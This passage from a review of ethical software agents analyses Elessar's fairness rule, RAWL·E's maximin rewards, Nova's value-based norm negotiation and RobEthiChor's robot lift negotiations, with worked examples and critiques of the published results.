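4. It combines the two into *Q* = *k*(*S* − *S*\*)/(*S*⁻ − *S*\*) + (1 − *k*)(*R* − *R*\*)/(*R*⁻ − *R*\*), where \* marks the lowest figure among the actions and ⁻ the highest. The number *k* sets how much the total counts against the largest loss, and here it is 0.5.
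5. It takes the action with the lowest *Q*, provided that this action leads by a threshold *h* or also ranks first on both *S* and *R*. Otherwise it may take any action whose *Q* is within *h* of the lowest.

Sharing with everyone gives Frank a loss of 1 × (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5 on security and Harold a loss of 4 × (1.5 − 0)/1.5 = 4 on privacy, so its *S* is 4.5 and its *R* is 4.

| Action | *S* | *R* | *Q* |
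|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6.0 | 4 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5.0 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.5/1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.17 |

The agent tells only Grace. This result holds for any *k* below 0.75, but it depends on Harold's weight for privacy. If that weight were 3 instead of 4, sharing with everyone would tie with telling only Grace at 0.50. The result also depends on the threshold *h*. Telling only Grace ranks first on *R* but not on *S*, and it leads on *Q* by 0.33, so if *h* were above 0.33, the agent could choose either action.

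### Is this fair to Frank?

Ajmeri and colleagues describe *R* as the worst individual regret and say that minimising it secures fairness, in line with Rawls's maximin. But *R* is the largest loss on a single value, and each person has several values. The paper doesn't add up the losses by person. Doing so with its own figures gives a different picture:

| Action | Frank's loss | Harold's loss | Larger loss |
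|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The chosen action causes the largest loss to any one person. Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, but *R* is only 2. If *R* instead measured the largest loss to a person, *Q* would be 0 for sharing with everyone, 0.50 for common friends and 0.67 for Grace, and the agent would share with everyone.

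The rule therefore favours people with one large concern over people with several moderate ones. Its choice also depends on how finely the designers divide up the values. Suppose they had treated Frank's pleasure and recognition as a single value, enjoyment, with a weight of 4. Telling only Grace would then give him a loss of 4 on that value, and *R* would be 4 for all three actions. The rule would choose sharing with everyone, which has the lowest *S*, even though neither Frank nor Harold had changed his mind.

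Maximin also concerns how well the worst-off person fares, whereas *R* measures how far someone falls short of the best available rating. To apply maximin directly, one can multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results for each person, as the paper's simulation does to measure a user's experience.

| Action | Frank | Harold | Total | Lower of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
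| Common friends | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Grace only | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

The choice now depends on the agent's posture. An agent that served Frank alone would share with everyone, and one that maximised total welfare would tell only Grace. Maximin ranks sharing with everyone and sharing with common friends equally, and rules out telling only Grace because that leaves Frank with 0.5. An agent that wanted the smallest gap in payoffs would share with common friends. Guilt, as Fehr and Schmidt model it, wouldn't help Harold, because sharing with everyone would be worth 5 − 3.5β to Frank's agent, which is more than either of the other actions for every β below 1. On these figures, *Elessar*'s choice is the utilitarian one.

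All of this assumes that a point in the paper's units means the same to Frank as to Harold, which nothing guarantees. If the agent measured each person's loss as a share of the most he could lose among these three actions, every action would give one of them a loss of 1.0. Telling only Grace would then be slightly better than sharing with everyone, with a combined loss of 1.0 against 1.1. So *Elessar* may have found the right action in Times Square, but the calculation doesn't show that Rawls's principle supports it. Rawls also meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for single decisions.

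A simpler reason to hold back is that Harold has forbidden public sharing, and Frank would be revealing Harold's whereabouts. Treating Harold's ban as a fixed limit would rule out public sharing, however much Frank enjoyed it. It wouldn't rule out sharing with common friends, though the paper rates Harold's privacy 0 in both cases. The agent could ask Harold whether he minds their friends knowing. If he doesn't, Frank could keep some of the pleasure and recognition he loses under the chosen action.

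If the agent multiplied Frank's figure by more than 1.33 before adding Harold's, sharing with everyone would score higher than telling only Grace. A developer that published a cap of 1.2 on this favouritism would therefore be committed to protecting Harold here, but one that published a cap of 1.5 would not.

### What the simulation found

Ajmeri and colleagues tested *Elessar* in simulated societies based on a survey of 58 university students, 81% of them men. The students chose whether to share their location with everyone, friends, companions or nobody in eight situations, including a graduation, a hurricane, and a visit to a bar with a fake ID. The researchers gave each of 580 agents one student's preferences and randomly assigned connected pairs to be family, friends, co-workers or strangers. The agents moved from place to place for 2,000 steps, and the researchers ran each setting three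 times.

They compared *Elessar* with three simpler strategies. An agent could follow only its own user's preferences, choose the policy that most of the people involved preferred, or choose the most restrictive policy that any of them preferred. These are the results for a society with mixed attitudes to privacy:

| Strategy | Mean experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Elessar* | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
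| Majority choice | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |
| User alone | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |

The worst experience is the lowest utility that anyone received in a single interaction, averaged over the run. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst experiences that people accumulated over 100 steps. Both measures compare people, whereas *R* compares single values. *Elessar* did best on both, so its rule protected individuals better in practice than the Times Square example suggests. But none of the rival strategies directly maximised the lowest experience or the total. Majority choice, for example, counts how many people prefer a policy, not how strongly they prefer it. The test therefore shows that *Elessar* beat three simple rules, but not how close it came to the best possible result on either measure.

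People did better on average when every agent considered its user's companions than when each served only its user. This supports the argument that Frank has his own reasons to want a considerate rule. More surprisingly, always deferring to whoever wanted the most privacy produced the lowest mean and the worst individual experiences, even in a society made up mostly of people who are cautious about privacy. Withholding information can also harm people, for instance when someone stuck in a hurricane wants others to know where they are.

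In a society where most people were casual about privacy, majority choice produced a slightly higher mean experience than *Elessar* (1.387 against 1.383), but its worst experience was lower (−0.921 against −0.667). (The paper's closing discussion attributes the higher mean to the cautious society, but its results table shows it in the casual one.) A strict utilitarian would therefore prefer majority choice there, while someone who cares about the worst outcome would accept *Elessar*'s 0.004 lower mean to improve it.

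The most important limitation is that the agents didn't have to learn what anyone wanted, because the researchers gave each agent its companions' preferences. They also preset the ratings to reflect the students' answers, so a policy scored highest for a user when it matched that user's stated choice, and lower the further it departed from it. A real agent might protect Harold from things he doesn't mind, or miss what he cares about most, and the simulation doesn't show how quickly *Elessar*'s advantage would shrink as such errors grew.

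### Maximin applied to whole agents

In 2022, Woodgate and Ajmeri called for agents to apply ethical principles systematically. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, put this into practice with RAWL·E, a design for agents that learn norms. They argue that methods that rely on people's existing preferences or behaviour risk perpetuating their flaws. If everyone in Frank's circle thought it fine to publish other people's locations, an agent that learned from them would publish locations too. RAWL·E therefore includes a principle that doesn't depend on what people currently do.

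RAWL·E avoids the problem with *R* by applying maximin to whole agents. An agent checks the lowest well-being in its society before and after each action. It rewards itself if the action raised that minimum and penalizes itself if the action lowered it. The paper compares the reward to happiness from helping others and the penalty to guilt. The agent adds this self-sanction to its ordinary rewards and learns from the total.

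The test world contains four agents that gather berries, eat them or throw them to one another. An agent's well-being is roughly the number of days it could survive on its health and the berries it carries, and one berry is worth ten days. Suppose the four agents could last 30, 15, 12 and 6 days. If the first throws a berry to the last, the figures become 20, 15, 12 and 16, leaving aside the day that passes. The total is still 63, so an agent that maximised total well-being would have no reason to throw the berry. But the minimum has risen from 6 to 12, so a RAWL·E agent gets its reward.

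In the experiment, the self-sanction added 0.4 to an agent's reward when its action raised the minimum and subtracted 0.4 when it could have raised the minimum but did something else. Eating a berry earned 0.8 and throwing one earned 0.5. When a throw would help the worst-off agent, throwing therefore brought an immediate reward of 0.9 and eating brought 0.4. Agents in the comparison group had no self-sanction and earned 1.0 for eating and 0.5 for throwing. The designers' choice of 0.4 determines how far an agent yields. Any value above 0.15 would have made helping the better choice in the short run.

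Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps for each group. In one scenario, each agent could pick berries only on its own allotment, and some allotments produced more than others.

| Average result | Comparison group | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being of any agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality in well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
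| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The lowest well-being rose, as expected, since the agents were rewarded for raising it. The rise in total well-being is more interesting because it shows that helping the worst-off need not reduce the total. However, the well-being score includes berries an agent carries but hasn't eaten. The differences in berries eaten, both by the agent that ate least and by the whole group, were not statistically significant.

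The self-sanction is also the same whether an action saves another agent from starving or barely improves its position. And because the method combines the self-sanction with ordinary rewards on one numerical scale, a large enough gain for an agent can outweigh any harm to others. Woodgate and colleagues recognise that this allows implicit trade-offs, and suggest adding explicit rules against unethical outcomes. Such rules would resemble the minimum duties that lawyers and therapists owe to outsiders. Woodgate and colleagues also expect different ethical principles to conflict in some cases, and want to study when.

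Agents in the berry world are much easier to compare than Frank and Harold. Every agent can see how the others are doing, and a day of survival is worth the same to all of them. The agents in each group also all follow the same rule, as they did in *Elessar*'s societies, so neither experiment shows how a considerate agent fares among agents that serve only their own users. Ajmeri and colleagues warn that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and think that sanctions and guilt will be needed to discourage this.

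## How can agents negotiate shared rules from their users' values?

However considerate an agent is, the people it affects depend on what that one agent decides. If those people have their own agents, the agents can agree on rules, for example about taking pictures on a railway platform, before any conflict arises.

### Positions and the concerns behind them

Suppose Charlie's agent asks for permission to photograph anyone, while the agent of the woman hiding from her former partner asks for a ban on photographs. No rule can grant both requests. But Charlie wants the pictures in order to travel safely, and the woman wants the ban so that nobody can trace her. A rule that agents must crop strangers out of their pictures could meet both needs.

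This approach is called interest-based negotiation. Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced it as advice for human negotiators, who often argue over positions (what each side asks for) and neglect the interests behind them. Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum applied the idea to software agents in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (2003). They argued that agents adopt preferences to pursue goals, so one agent may be able to influence what another prefers.

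Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010), in *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, give the example of a customer who wants to hire a car for four days. The seller won't go below $300, which is more than the customer can afford, so bargaining over the price fails. If the seller instead asks what the car is for, the customer explains that he has to get to a conference in Sydney. The seller offers him a plane ticket for $250, and he accepts. If the seller makes the same profit on the ticket as on the car, neither side gives anything up. The customer has to reveal why he wanted the car, but not the most he would pay.

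The researchers then simulated agents that had several possible plans for reaching a goal and misjudged the value of each other's resources by up to 70%. Some agents could only bargain. Others could also ask for the goal behind a request and suggest a cheaper plan. When both sides could ask, they made more and better deals but exchanged more messages. When only one side could ask, it sometimes did worse than if it had only bargained. Its suggestions gave the partner new plans to try, while it dropped one of its own plans after each failed round and could run out. Pasquier and colleagues attribute this partly to their bargaining strategy, which they designed for cases where both sides can ask.

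Murukannaiah and colleagues proposed a form of negotiation based on values, in which each offer is a set of rules for a whole system. They intended it for stakeholders whose requirements conflict even though their value preferences are similar.

### Taking turns

Agents also need a procedure for exchanging offers. In the alternating-offers protocol for two parties, one side makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) extends this protocol to any number of parties. The parties take turns in a fixed order and can respond only to the latest offer. An offer becomes the agreement once all the other parties have accepted it in succession. The negotiation fails if anyone walks away or the deadline passes.

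For example, Charlie's agent might propose a rule that agents may photograph anyone. The railway's agent replaces this with a rule that agents must crop strangers out. If the woman's agent accepts the new rule, and Charlie's agent then accepts it too, it is adopted. Every party has a veto, which protects the woman from being outvoted but also lets any one traveller block a rule that everyone else wants.

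The 2017 paper also tests a variant in which everyone first makes an offer and then votes on all of them. Three agents negotiated in ten scenarios with a three-minute deadline. Taking turns produced higher total utility than voting in every scenario, by between 0.06 and 0.35 out of a possible 3. One likely reason is that voting takes time. The agents completed about 3,000 rounds with voting and 15,000 without. Because they lowered their demands as the deadline approached, having fewer rounds may have meant larger drops between offers, causing them to miss good deals. The researchers had not yet compared the protocols over an equal number of rounds.

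### Commitments, prohibitions and authorizations

*Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) puts value-based negotiation into practice with a framework in which agents bargain over norms. Its main example is a dispute about patients' records between a hospital, which cares most about privacy, and a government agency, which cares most about national security.

Nova writes a norm as *t*(subject, object, antecedent, consequent). The subject is the party that the norm governs, and the object is the party on the other side of it. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the act it concerns. The type *t* is one of three:

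| Type | Example | Who is accountable if someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A physician commits to the hospital to treat patients | The physician |
| Prohibition | The hospital prohibits a physician from disclosing patients' information | The physician |
| Authorization | The hospital authorizes a government officer to see a patient's information if the officer presents a case | The hospital |

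The first two norms are unconditional, so they take effect from the start. The authorization takes effect only when the officer presents a case, and it expires if the officer misses a deadline for presenting one.

An authorization is stronger than ordinary permission because a hospital that authorizes access must make that access possible, not just allow it. If the officer presents a case and then can't get into the records, the hospital has broken the norm. The formal definition also counts the norm as broken whenever the officer never looks at the records, so under a literal reading the hospital would be at fault even if the officer had lost interest.

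### How acts promote values

To judge an offer, an agent has to know how the acts in it affect its user's values. Nova stores this knowledge in an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and the relations between them. For instance, the ontology records that a physician is a kind of hospital staff and that obtaining a patient's consent promotes privacy. It can also rank two acts by how well they promote a value. Written consent ranks above verbal consent for privacy because it leaves a record, but below it for patient safety because verbal consent is quicker to get in an emergency.

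The agent uses these entries to work out whether a whole norm promotes a value. A commitment or authorization promotes a value if its consequent promotes that value and is better for it than the antecedent. Logging out protects privacy better than using a shared computer does, so a commitment to log out after using one promotes privacy. The test is reversed for prohibitions. Reading a patient's file promotes patient safety, so a rule that physicians must not read the files of patients they aren't treating demotes patient safety.

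An agent that receives an offer can revise it in three ways:

- **Actors.** It can replace the subject or object, for example by narrowing "everyone" to "the government agency".
- **Propositions.** It can change the antecedent or the consequent, for example by adding a condition or by allowing officers to see records but not share them.
- **Type.** It can turn an authorization into a prohibition, or the reverse.

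### Scoring a revision

Each user gives every value a weight, and the weights add up to 1. To score a revision of an offer, the agent adds the weight of each value for which the revision makes the offer better and subtracts the weight of each value for which it makes the offer worse.

Suppose that the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3, and that the agency's weights are the reverse. Narrowing access from the whole agency to one officer is better for privacy and worse for security:

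- Hospital: 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4
- Agency: 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4

The agent starts from the other side's offer and applies revisions with positive scores, then revises the results in the same way. This produces a graph in which each node is a possible offer and each edge is one of these revisions. An offer's score is the sum of the scores of the revisions that lead to it. If several routes lead to the same offer, the agent uses the highest total.

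The choice of route matters a great deal. Consider a small version of the dispute, in which a rule either authorizes or prohibits access, covers the whole agency or one officer, and applies always or only when there is a national security case. If the agency opens by asking for unlimited access, the hospital's agent can get to a complete ban in one step, for a score of 0.4. But it can also go the long way round:

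1. One officer may always see the records.
2. One officer may see them in a security case.
3. One officer must not see them in a security case.
4. Nobody in the agency may see them in a security case.
5. Nobody in the agency may ever see them.

Each step favours privacy over security and adds 0.4, so the ban gets a score of 2.0.

### Four turns of bargaining

Aydoğan and colleagues illustrate the process with a short negotiation. The scores below come from the small version of the dispute. The agency's scores use its own weights and start with the complete ban, which was the hospital's first reply.

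| Turn | Proposed by | Rule | Hospital's score | Agency's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency | The whole agency may always see patients' information | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Hospital | The whole agency must never see it | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | Agency | The whole agency may see it in a security case | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Hospital | One officer may see it in a security case | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The hospital replies to the opening demand by changing the norm's type. The agency changes it back but concedes a condition, and the hospital then narrows the subject. Neither side proposed the final rule at the start. Aydoğan and colleagues consider this an advantage over earlier methods, which resolved a conflict by adopting one side's norm or the other's.

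In every row the scores add up to 2.0, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. This happens because the two sides' weights are mirror images and every revision trades one value for the other. Both sides could gain only from a revision that helps one value without harming the other. Suppose officers could read records at the hospital instead of taking copies away, and this served national security equally well. Changing "copy" to "read on site" would then score +0.7 for the hospital and +0.3 for the agency, making it the equivalent of the plane ticket to Sydney.

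Nova's scoring depends on which way a revision moves a value, but not on how far. In the small dispute, a hospital that gave privacy a weight of 0.51 would rank the eight rules exactly as it does with 0.7, and would also open with a complete ban. Lowering that weight by just 0.01, to 0.5, would make every revision score 0, so the hospital's agent would find nothing to improve and would immediately accept the agency's demand for unlimited access.

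### Conceding and accepting

Nova's agent starts with the offers it likes best and concedes as the deadline approaches. It measures how demanding an offer is by its depth, the number of steps on the longest route to it from the starting point. In the small dispute, a complete ban has a depth of 5, and letting one officer see the records in a security case has a depth of 2. The published formula for the depth the agent should aim at is:

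target depth = maximum depth × *t*_c / *t*_d

Here *t*_c is the current time and *t*_d is the deadline. But this formula does the opposite of what the text around it describes. The fraction grows as time passes, so the target depth would rise, and the agent would demand more and more. The accepted manuscript by Aydoğan and colleagues has the same formula, so the error didn't arise when the journal typeset the article. With a maximum depth of 5 and a deadline of five minutes, the two readings give:

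| Minutes gone | Formula as published | Behaviour as described |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

The description is almost certainly right. Under the published formula, the agent would begin with a target depth of 0, which is the other side's own offer, and accept it at once. In the experiment, however, people bargained with Nova for more than eight rounds on average. The hospital's first reply in the sample negotiation is also a complete ban, as the description implies. The text refers to "remaining time", so the simplest correction is to read *t*_c as the time left, or to replace the fraction with 1 − *t*_c/*t*_d. Aydoğan and colleagues' 2017 paper contains a similar mistake, calling *t* the remaining time in a formula that makes sense only if *t* is the elapsed time.

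When several offers have the target depth, the agent keeps those with the highest score and chooses the one most similar to the other side's latest offer. The agent accepts the other side's offer instead if it scores at least as high as the one the agent is about to make.

In the sample negotiation, the hospital's agent would aim for a depth of 2 after three minutes. Its best offer at that depth, access for one officer in a security case, is worth 0.8. The agency's latest offer is worth 0.4, so the hospital's agent would make a counteroffer. A minute later, the target depth would be 1, and the agent would accept the agency's 0.4 offer. At the deadline, the target depth would be 0 and the agent would accept even the agency's opening demand, so someone who knew this could get that demand accepted by repeating it until the deadline.

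### What the experiment found

Aydoğan and colleagues tested Nova with 16 computer science students, who bargained for the government agency while the software represented the hospital. Each student had five minutes to negotiate with Nova and another five with a simpler agent that conceded one step at a time, regardless of the time left. Seven students were assigned to the challenging setting, where they had to obtain unconditional access to patients' data. The other nine were assigned to the concession setting, where they could settle for access by one officer who presented a national security case.

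Social welfare in the table is the average of the two sides' scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three rows come from the students' questionnaires.

| Average result | Challenging: Nova | Challenging: simpler agent | Concession: Nova | Concession: simpler agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| Rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 |
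| Collaboration (1–7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78 | 3.33 |
| Transparency (1–7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.00 |

The differences in social welfare were large but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08 in the challenging setting and *p* = 0.09 in the concession setting). The differences in the number of rounds were not significant either. In the concession setting, the students rated Nova significantly higher on all three questions, though with nine people the results for collaboration and transparency only just reached the usual cut-off. In the challenging setting, none of the three ratings differed significantly. Aydoğan and colleagues attribute the agreement result mainly to one student, who gave Nova 1 and the simpler agent 10 after reaching similar agreements with both.

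According to the paper's abstract, Nova reaches better agreements, but the figures suggest that it only reached agreement more often. Three students in each setting made no deal with the simpler agent. If those failures counted as 0, the other students' deals with it averaged about 0.5 in both settings, the same as Nova's. Any deal between sides with opposite preferences would be expected to average 0.5. In the small version of the dispute, all eight rules average exactly 0.5 because one side's gain is the other's loss.

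Reaching agreement still has some value. Negotiations with the simpler agent often lasted 10 to 15 rounds, as the two sides exchanged authorizations and prohibitions, and ended in a prohibition or no deal. Most negotiations with Nova ended in an authorization, which is what the students wanted. One student continued for five rounds after Nova first offered an authorization, to revise its details.

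The order of the negotiations makes the comparison less reliable. Both groups were told to negotiate with Nova first and the simpler agent second, but not which was which. The students may have been tired by the second negotiation, or may have judged it against their result in the first. The transparency score is also narrower than its name suggests, since it records only whether the opponent "negotiated in a way that made sense to me". Nova didn't tell the students what the hospital valued, ask what they valued, or try to infer it from their offers. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that a later version could disclose its priorities and explain why it rejects an offer. They cite a 2013 study in which people who could learn each other's private objectives reached better agreements.

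The test was also narrower than the problem the paper sets out. That problem has three parties, because the hospital's administrators put patient safety first and its legal department puts privacy first. In the experiment, two parties with opposite priorities bargained over a single norm. Murukannaiah and colleagues had a different situation in mind, in which people with similar values disagree about what to do. The patients whose records were at stake had no agent, so their privacy counted only as far as the hospital cared about it.

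### Who writes the ontology?

Nova's ontology has a public and a private part. All the agents share the public part, which fixes the names of roles, acts and values. The private part is one user's value grounding, a record of how acts affect that user's values. An agent could learn this grounding from its user, and would only need to know whether an act is better or worse for a value, not by how much.

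Someone has to write the public part before the bargaining starts, and whoever writes it decides what anyone can propose. In the experiment the researchers wrote it, and they don't propose a way for stakeholders to write or amend one. The students built their offers from menus, with conditions such as a police warrant or the patient's consent. A student who wanted the hospital to notify patients after the agency had seen their records could not have proposed that. Reading records on site, which would help both sides, is also an option only if someone has thought to include it.

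The ontology also affects the scores, because Nova counts steps. If the ontology's author added "department" as a role between the agency and the officer, narrowing access from the agency to one officer would take two steps and be worth +0.8 to the hospital instead of +0.4. The hospital's agent would then rank a narrower subject above a security condition, although the hospital's values hadn't changed. A party that controlled the ontology could therefore steer the result without making an offer.

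Letting the hospital or the agency write the public part alone would therefore be risky. Liscio and colleagues want representative stakeholders to help list values, and these stakeholders could also review the roles and acts. They could include patients, who would then have some influence on the rules even without agents of their own. Measuring how far each revision moves a value, instead of counting steps, would make the scores depend less on the vocabulary, but users would have to supply or confirm much more detailed groundings.

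### Other ways to arrive at rules

Earlier researchers mostly looked for ways to repair conflicting norms. Aydoğan and colleagues describe a 2009 method that narrows a prohibition until it no longer conflicts with an obligation, and a 2016 method that chooses among conflicting commitments while a system is running. A 2007 framework comes closer to negotiation. An agent that receives an unsuitable offer looks for the smallest set of conditions that would make it acceptable. However, the agent accepts any offer compatible with its interests, so it doesn't try for a better deal.

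A 2009 protocol let agents negotiate sanctions along with norms, but Nova doesn't. An agreement reached through Nova specifies who is accountable to whom, but not what happens to an officer who looks at records without a case. This limits what the hospital can safely concede. It might let a whole department see records if it could withdraw access after a single misuse, but otherwise insist on one officer.

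*MOPaC* (2022) describes a later protocol for negotiations in which only some of the parties need to agree. On the platform, most travellers' agents could then adopt a rule about cropping even if one refused. This would suit people who want to coordinate among themselves, but it does less for someone who needs protection from the party that refuses. If Charlie's agent stayed out, it could go on sending pictures of the woman to his friends. To protect her, the railway would have to impose the rule on all its passengers, and it would need to justify binding those who hadn't agreed.

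Agents can also arrive at norms without exchanging offers. In Woodgate and colleagues' RAWL·E (2024), agents learn norms from rewards that encourage them to help whoever is worst off. Nobody has to write an ontology of norms, although the designers still choose the actions and the rewards. But users can't read and reject a proposed rule before their agents start acting on it. Agents could first agree on a shared value system, as in Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method (2026), but they would still have to negotiate rules. A hospital and an agency that agreed on how much privacy matters could still disagree about whether one officer or a whole department should see a patient's file.

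Aydoğan and colleagues expect agents to renegotiate their rules when circumstances change, which matters because people tend to discover a rule's drawbacks only after living with it. If every security case turned out to need three officers, the agency could ask to widen the authorization, and the hospital could ask for a warrant in return.

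## How can agents settle a single conflict as it arises?

Suppose two robots reach an airport lift at the same moment, each pushing a passenger in a wheelchair, and the lift has room for only one robot and its passenger. The robots have a second or two to decide who goes first, whereas the students who bargained with Nova had five minutes. But the robots only have to settle this one case, not agree on a norm for many later ones as the students had to.

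Settling a single conflict is easier in some ways than agreeing on a rule. There are few possible outcomes, and the agents can use facts that nobody knew when the airport wrote its rules, such as that one passenger's flight is about to board. But the agents have little time to consult their users, and they need a fallback in case they can't agree, because someone still has to take the lift.

### Two robots and one lift

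*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for conflicts like this. The robots always obey laws and regulations and negotiate only about what those leave open.

Each user grades a list of dispositions in an app, where a disposition is a willingness to give precedence to people in a particular condition, such as being elderly or injured. The grades vary by context and together make up the user's ethical profile. Alice, an athlete with a leg injury, gives injured people a 3 at an airport and a 4 in a hospital. Her grade covers anyone who is injured, including herself, so she can't just tell the robot to put her first.

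Alice also records which conditions apply to her, and her robot can add others by scanning her boarding card. Bob, an elderly traveller whose flight is about to board, does the same with his robot.

The robots then take turns making offers. An offer names a task, here taking the lift, and discloses some of the user's conditions. The first offer discloses one condition and each later offer adds another. The receiving robot judges an offer by its own user's grades:

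utility = total grade of the conditions in the offer − total grade of its own user's conditions

The second total covers all of its own user's conditions, including any it hasn't disclosed. The robot then follows these rules:

1. If the utility is above 0, it accepts, and the other user goes first.
2. Otherwise, if it has an offer left, it makes a counteroffer.
3. If it has no offers left, it sends an empty one, which lets it go on hearing the other robot's offers.
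4. If it has no offers left and has just received an empty one, it quits without an agreement.

At the airport, Alice's grades are 2 for elderly people, 3 for injured people and 5 for people in an emergency. Bob's robot makes the first offer.

| Offer | From | Conditions disclosed | Utility to the receiver | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob's robot | Elderly | 2 − 4 = −2 | Alice's robot rejects it |
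| 2 | Alice's robot | Injured | At most 5 − 7 = −2 | Bob's robot rejects it |
| 3 | Bob's robot | Elderly, boarding emergency | 2 + 5 − 4 = 3 | Alice's robot accepts it |

Bob takes the lift, and Alice waits or looks for another one. The paper doesn't fully document the numbers. The 4 for Alice's own conditions is 3 for her injury plus, apparently, 1 for a fear of flying, which has no published grade. The paper gives 7 for Bob's own conditions but doesn't give his grade for injury, so the table uses the highest grade on the five-point scale for it. Leaving out Alice's fear of flying would not change any of the responses.

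The order in which the robots disclose conditions affects how much private information they reveal. A robot starts with the conditions its own user grades highest, because it doesn't know the other user's grades. If Bob's robot had mentioned the emergency first, the utility to Alice would have been 5 − 4 = 1, and her robot would have accepted immediately, without either robot disclosing Bob's age or Alice's injury.

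Neither robot adds up the two users' gains and losses, although Memon and colleagues describe the comparison as utilitarian. Alice's robot checks only whether Bob has the stronger claim by Alice's standards. Adding up grades also favours people with many conditions, since three mild ones graded 2 each would outweigh an emergency graded 5. The designers can therefore affect the result by listing one difficulty as two conditions, much as whoever writes Nova's ontology can by adding a role.

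### When the robots don't agree

The researchers ran the system on two TurtleBot 4 robots with ten invented users. They paired each user with every other, which gave 45 pairs, and had each pair negotiate four times at an airport and four times in a hospital, where the robots met in a narrow corridor. These are the results for the 180 runs in each place:

| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 140 runs (77.8%) | 132 runs (73.3%) |
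| No agreement | 40 runs (22.2%) | 48 runs (26.7%) |

A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and never much more than one second. For 16 of the 45 pairs, the result differed between the airport and the hospital.

In the runs without an agreement, Alice and the other user each had the stronger claim, or an equal one, by their own grades. Two passengers with identical conditions would also never agree, because a robot accepts only a utility above 0 and a tie doesn't meet that threshold. When the robots can't agree, they fall back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served, which ignores everything they have just disclosed. Two of the invented users share the names Alice and Bob with the users in the worked example, but have fuller profiles. They reached no agreement at the airport, but in the hospital Alice went first because Bob's profile there favours injured people.

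The opposite problem can arise if both users are inclined to give way. Suppose Alice is injured and grades elderly people 4 and injured people 2, while Bob is elderly and has the reverse grades. If Bob's robot makes the first offer, Alice's robot accepts and Bob goes first. If Alice's robot starts, Alice goes first. In the experiment, the result never depended on which robot started, so this case apparently didn't come up.

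Every result matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles and a second researcher had independently checked. This confirms that the software follows its own rules. It doesn't show whether real passengers would accept the results, because the researchers didn't ask any. Memon and colleagues plan studies with real users.

The profiles also don't record what happened earlier in the day. The robots delete the passengers' information when the mission ends, so a passenger with generous grades could give way at every lift and never get a turn in exchange. A standing rule or a record of past concessions could prevent this.

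### How the system scales

To find out what slows the negotiations down, the researchers generated random users with much longer profiles. They ran the negotiation software on the robots or on a separate computer connected to them. The times are averages in seconds.

| Dispositions in the profile | Conditions that apply to the user | On the robots | On a separate computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 2.96 | 1.34 |
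| 50 | 25 | 2.69 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.74 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 50 | 5.27 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 100 | 11.5 | 6.25 |

In the first three rows, the length of the profile hardly affects the time. The time depends on how many conditions the robots may have to disclose, because each one can add a round of messages, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Eleven seconds would be too long at a lift, but none of the ten invented users had more than eight conditions. The robots could save time by disclosing several conditions at once, but users would have somewhat less privacy.

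### One robot and several users

RobEthiChor handles two robots with one user each. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to a single robot that someone interrupts during a task. In its example, which also calls the two people Alice and Bob, a robot in a shopping centre is urgently taking Alice and her small child to the bathroom when Bob, an elderly man, asks it to take him to the pharmacy.

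The robot has both users' profiles and takes each side in turn. On Alice's side, it applies her grades, which give Bob 2 for his age and Alice 7 (4 for the child and 3 for the urgency), so it rejects his offer. It then takes Bob's side and applies his grades. These also favour Alice, with 5 for people with small children and 4 for elderly people, so Bob's side accepts and the robot continues to the bathroom.

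In simulation, the robot produced the expected result in all 90 test cases, which covered 45 pairs of invented users and tested each user interrupting the other. Decisions took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including about a second to load the new user's data. Neither user learns the other's conditions, but both have to trust the same robot with all their information. For some emergencies, the robot requires proof, such as a boarding pass, because a user could otherwise get its help by making a false claim.

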